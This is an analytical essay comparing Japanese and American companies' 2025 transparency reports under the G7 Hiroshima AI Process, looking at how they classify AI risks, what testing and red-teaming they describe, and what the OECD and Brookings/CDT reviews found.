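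The length of the reports doesn't show that the American companies disclosed twice as much. Every report reprints all 39 questions, so a good part of a short one is the OECD's own text. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a title that all the companies' reports share, nearly every answer refers the reader to the Transparency Hub, a part of Anthropic's website. The answer on how Anthropic classifies risks only names the section of the Hub to look in. The linked pages may well be detailed, but Anthropic can change them after filing the report.

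Some of the longer reports contain padding. Microsoft (2025) opens with general remarks on AI governance and includes one paragraph of them twice, while NEC (2025) repeats the same sentence about security measures in three parts of one answer. A short answer can also be more informative than a long one. When asked about the sources of its training data, Preferred Networks (2025) wrote a single sentence and linked to a blog post and a research paper on its language model PLaMo 100B. Fujitsu (2025) wrote several paragraphs on how it records its data sources and shares them with customers, but did not name any source.

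### How the companies classify risks

Question 1a, on how a company defines or classifies AI risks, is a fairer test of a report's informativeness than length because every company has to have some answer to it. NTT (2025) sorts uses of AI into unacceptable, high and limited risk, and prohibits those it classes as unacceptable. Under a later question, it says its definitions draw on the European Union's AI Act and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. NTT names the levels but gives no example of a use at any of them.

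The other Japanese answers are vaguer. KDDI (2025) classifies risks by use case and cites its own AI principles and three outside frameworks, but names no categories. NEC looks for risks by following the flow of data through a system's life and adds what it finds to a company-wide list, but does not say which risks it has found. Preferred Networks says in one sentence that it follows the AI Guidelines for Business and QA4AI, a set of Japanese quality guidelines. Fujitsu uses its own tool, which sorts risks according to European ethics guidelines, and Hitachi (2025) begins with its ethical principles, which set standards for planning, introducing and maintaining AI.

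OpenAI (2025) requires adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches a "High" level of capability in a dangerous area, and before further developing one that reaches a "Critical" level. It also lists eight kinds of risk, from help with chemical attacks to worse performance for some groups of users. Microsoft names three capabilities that trigger extra review: help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, and expert-level work without supervision. It promises to pause development if it cannot reduce a risk enough.

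An outsider could in principle hold OpenAI or Microsoft to these statements by asking what level a new model had reached and what the company did about it. NTT's ban on unacceptable uses is also a commitment, but nobody outside NTT can tell what it covers. The American answers have gaps too, since neither gives the test result that would put a model in the high category.

In their sections on risk, the five Japanese companies (NTT, KDDI, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks) write mainly about bias, copyright, privacy, false answers and security flaws. None of them discusses chemical or biological weapons, or models that copy themselves, although the Code of Conduct names both.

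### Policies and results

A company can describe a sound policy without showing that it works. Question 1e is about the metrics a company uses to evaluate risk, and question 1c is about how it tests its systems. The table shows what seven companies wrote about metrics and testing in the first section of the form, alongside the figures they gave there.

| Company | Metrics and tests described | Figures given |
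|---|---|---|
| NTT | A standard check sheet for every AI project; outside red-teaming for language models offered to the public | None |
| KDDI | Quantitative and qualitative criteria in its internal rules; interviews by internal auditors | None |
| NEC | Security checklists; severity scores for software flaws before shipment | None |
| Preferred Networks | Metrics from the AI Guidelines for Business, which it does not name | None |
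| Fujitsu | An automatic scanner for weaknesses in language models; simulated attacks | More than 7,700 weaknesses covered by the scanner |
| OpenAI | Rate of flagged outputs, quality scores, differences between groups of users; outside red-teaming | More than 100 outside testers, working in 45 languages, for the model GPT-4o |
| Microsoft | Automated attacks on a model, with another model judging the responses and people checking the judgements | Popularity of a testing tool it has released |

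None of these figures is a test result. Fujitsu's 7,700 is the number of known weaknesses its scanner looks for, and the company does not say how many it found in its own products or how many it fixed. OpenAI's 100 testers show how much effort went into the work, but their findings are in a separate document, the GPT-4o system card, which OpenAI links to. Much of Microsoft's answer about metrics explains why current tests are unreliable, which is useful but is not a measurement.

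NEC's severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale from 0 to 10 for software flaws. The scale is better suited to a flaw that lets an intruder into a server than to biased advice from a chatbot. NEC tests AI for bias before shipping, using test data it built itself, but it reports no scores from those tests.

The Japanese companies do have test results, and several explain who sees them. Preferred Networks does not disclose its results unless a contract requires it. NTT reports them to customers who buy systems that use a language model to look up information in a collection of documents. Fujitsu offers customers accuracy figures and assessments of a model's weaknesses during contract negotiations, and NEC reports to each customer separately while keeping its internal rules confidential. This is normal for companies that sell mainly to other businesses.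 Prospective customers can learn from the reports what to ask for, but journalists and researchers learn only that the results exist. The American developers refer more often to results that anyone can read, which may be a bigger advantage than the length of their reports.

A few Japanese answers are specific enough for someone to prove them wrong, which makes them more useful than general promises to respect human rights. KDDI states that its subsidiary ELYZA, which develops language models, obeys robots.txt when it collects web pages. NEC changed its policy on image generation because it saw a higher risk of copyright infringement than with text. Preferred Networks reports that it has had no incidents involving advanced AI.

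### Plans and existing practice

It is often hard to tell whether a company already does what it describes. Preferred Networks wrote under question 1c that it was "considering" red-teaming for its language models. Three questions later, it wrote that an outside organisation "will" do the testing. In its answers on copyright and incidents, it wrote that it conducts red-teaming tests "as necessary". These statements could all be true if, for instance, the company had tested some products but not its language models. But a reader cannot tell whether anyone had tried to attack PLaMo, its language model, before customers received it.

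NTT is more open about what it lacks. It had no rewards for reporting flaws, and it had not yet set up help desks for individual projects, started monitoring what users type and what the system answers, or published a transparency report. These admissions may make NTT look less advanced than a company that describes only its policies.

NTT's report is less clear about who is in charge. A case study by NTT's Muneki Nemoto in the University of Tokyo handbook describes Co-Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers, whose main duties include managing AI risks. These posts do not appear in NTT's April 2025 report. NTT may have created them later, or left them out because the form had no direct question about which executive was responsible.

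KDDI's report, which Koichi Takagi drafted with ChatGPT and similar tools, is based mainly on published material. Most answers cite a KDDI policy, an annual report or a web page, and many refer back to an earlier answer. When asked how it tests systems before release, KDDI describes auditors' interviews about a checklist and advisory board meetings, but no technical test.

Using a language model to rearrange public information is acceptable, but it limits what the report can add. Someone who has read KDDI's website would learn little from the report, although a newcomer would save time by having the links in one place. Several linked pages are only in Japanese, so the short English summary may be all that readers who don't know Japanese can use.

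### What two reviews found

Two reviews have looked at the reports as a group. One of them, the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025), covers the 20 reports available by then, seven of them Japanese. It goes through the form's topics and describes what organisations said they did. The OECD found their approaches to risk very diverse but broadly in line with frameworks such as its own AI principles. The Japanese answers to question 1a fit that description well.

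The OECD also saw in the reports a "cultural shift towards voluntary transparency". The reports are limited evidence of such a shift because they came from only 20 organisations, all of which had volunteered to take part. The OECD also runs the scheme and has an interest in its growth. It did not verify the companies' statements, so its review is a reasonable guide to what they claim, but not to whether the claims are true.

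Bogen and colleagues, from Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, published their study in January 2026. They read 24 reports and interviewed designers of the framework, employees of large developers and others, but do not state how many people they interviewed. They also surveyed 110 people, whom they found through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the respondents do not represent the AI field as a whole. Among respondents who gave their affiliation, researchers were the largest group.

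The main finding about the reports is that most answers, even the relatively detailed ones, were general and hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show how well these worked. Most companies did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, and some of these companies gave links instead of answers.

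Bogen and colleagues do not publish a table of how they judged each report, so readers cannot check what they mean by "most" and "rarely". But the individual reports support their findings. The table above contains no test results, and Preferred Networks' answers on red-teaming illustrate the confusion between plans and practice.

They also found that telecommunications operators and IT services firms fitted AI into their existing committees, security rules and legal reviews. These firms showed "institutional discipline but limited engagement with AI-specific challenges", such as the risks of the most advanced models. At least five of the nine Japanese companies belong to this group: KDDI, NTT, SoftBank, Fujitsu and NEC.

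This judgement is about a type of company, not about Japan. Bogen and colleagues do not compare countries, and TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, falls into the same group. The description also fits some Japanese firms better than others. KDDI's checklist and auditors match it closely, but Fujitsu fits less well because it has a scanner and filters made specifically for language models.

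This study is more independent than the OECD's because Brookings does not run the scheme. However, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, give money to Brookings, and one of the researchers, Joshua Meltzer, had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. Brookings disclosed both facts. The study is critical of the large AI developers, which makes it harder to argue that the donors got a favourable review. It suggests that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail and point readers to documents they control.

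### Three replies to the criticism

The form partly explains why the reports lack detail. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that many questions asked whether an organisation did something, without asking what it did. On privacy, for example, companies tended to confirm that they had policies without describing them. Fujitsu answered question 1e, which has several parts, without mentioning metrics. Still, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote far more in reply to the same questions, so the form cannot be the whole explanation.

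Many of the companies also do not build the most powerful models. NTT explained that some of its systems use existing models without further training, which leaves it with little to report about protecting model weights. A company that sells a tool for searching office documents has less reason than OpenAI to test for help with biological weapons. This is a fair defence for leaving out some subjects, but a weaker one for leaving out numbers, because a company can measure how often a document search gives wrong answers. Some of the Japanese companies also do build models, including Preferred Networks, which developed PLaMo, and KDDI, which owns ELYZA.

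Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also defends the scheme by pointing to its effects inside companies. Bogen and colleagues agree that writing a report can help a company find gaps and settle who is responsible for what. Their survey asked organisations that had filed reports whether the process had encouraged changes to internal policies, but they do not publish the count of answers. The benefit is plausible, but it is separate from how informative the reports are, since a company could carry out the same review and publish nothing.

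### Checking and comparing

Neither review compared companies' claims with their conduct, and the OECD does not check answers before publishing them, so even simple mistakes can remain. KDDI's report, for example, contains a harmless error that a Japanese official would have spotted in seconds. It attributes the AI Guidelines for Business to the communications and education ministries, but the communications ministry wrote them with the economy ministry.

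Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies disclose whether someone independent has reviewed any part of a report and, if so, who reviewed it, when, and what they found. They do not propose that the OECD audit every report. They also recommend more quantitative measures and a set of minimum expectations, such as explaining who can stop a risky project and whether the safety team is independent of the product team. These would be improvements, although the researchers warn that asking for too much detail could discourage smaller companies.

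The reports are also hard to compare because they differ in scope and perspective. Of the 24 organisations, 13 described company-wide practices, 10 mixed these with details of particular systems, and one concentrated on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, and the rest combined the two or took another approach. KDDI and NTT are both telecommunications groups, but on data quality KDDI describes the work of one subsidiary and NTT describes the language models it provides. One answer might seem better than the other only because the companies chose different subjects.

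Microsoft, which helped develop Version 2.0 of the form, argues that nobody can assess progress properly if every organisation measures AI risks in its own way, according to IT Brief Australia, a trade publication. It is working with MLCommons, an industry body, on shared tests that would cover areas such as performance in different languages and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Large developers such as Microsoft would find these tests easier to run than small companies would.

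Companies told Ema's team that they objected to ranking. Their objection is partly reasonable, because they chose such different subjects for their reports. But Bogen and colleagues suspect that some companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices.

### The reports filed again in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the first and second reports from the six Japanese companies that filed twice, although the OECD's next analysis could include one. NTT's reports would be a good place to start, because the first contained so many plans. A reader could check the second for the help desks, monitoring, transparency report and group-wide training materials that NTT was preparing in April 2025.

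The new form makes such comparisons harder in one respect. If a company did not mention outside experts in 2025 but ticks the box for them in 2026, it may have started consulting them, or it may have done so all along and reported it only because the form listed it. The written answers should be better evidence of change, particularly if companies give dates. Preferred Networks has not filed again, so its three accounts of red-teaming remain unchanged.
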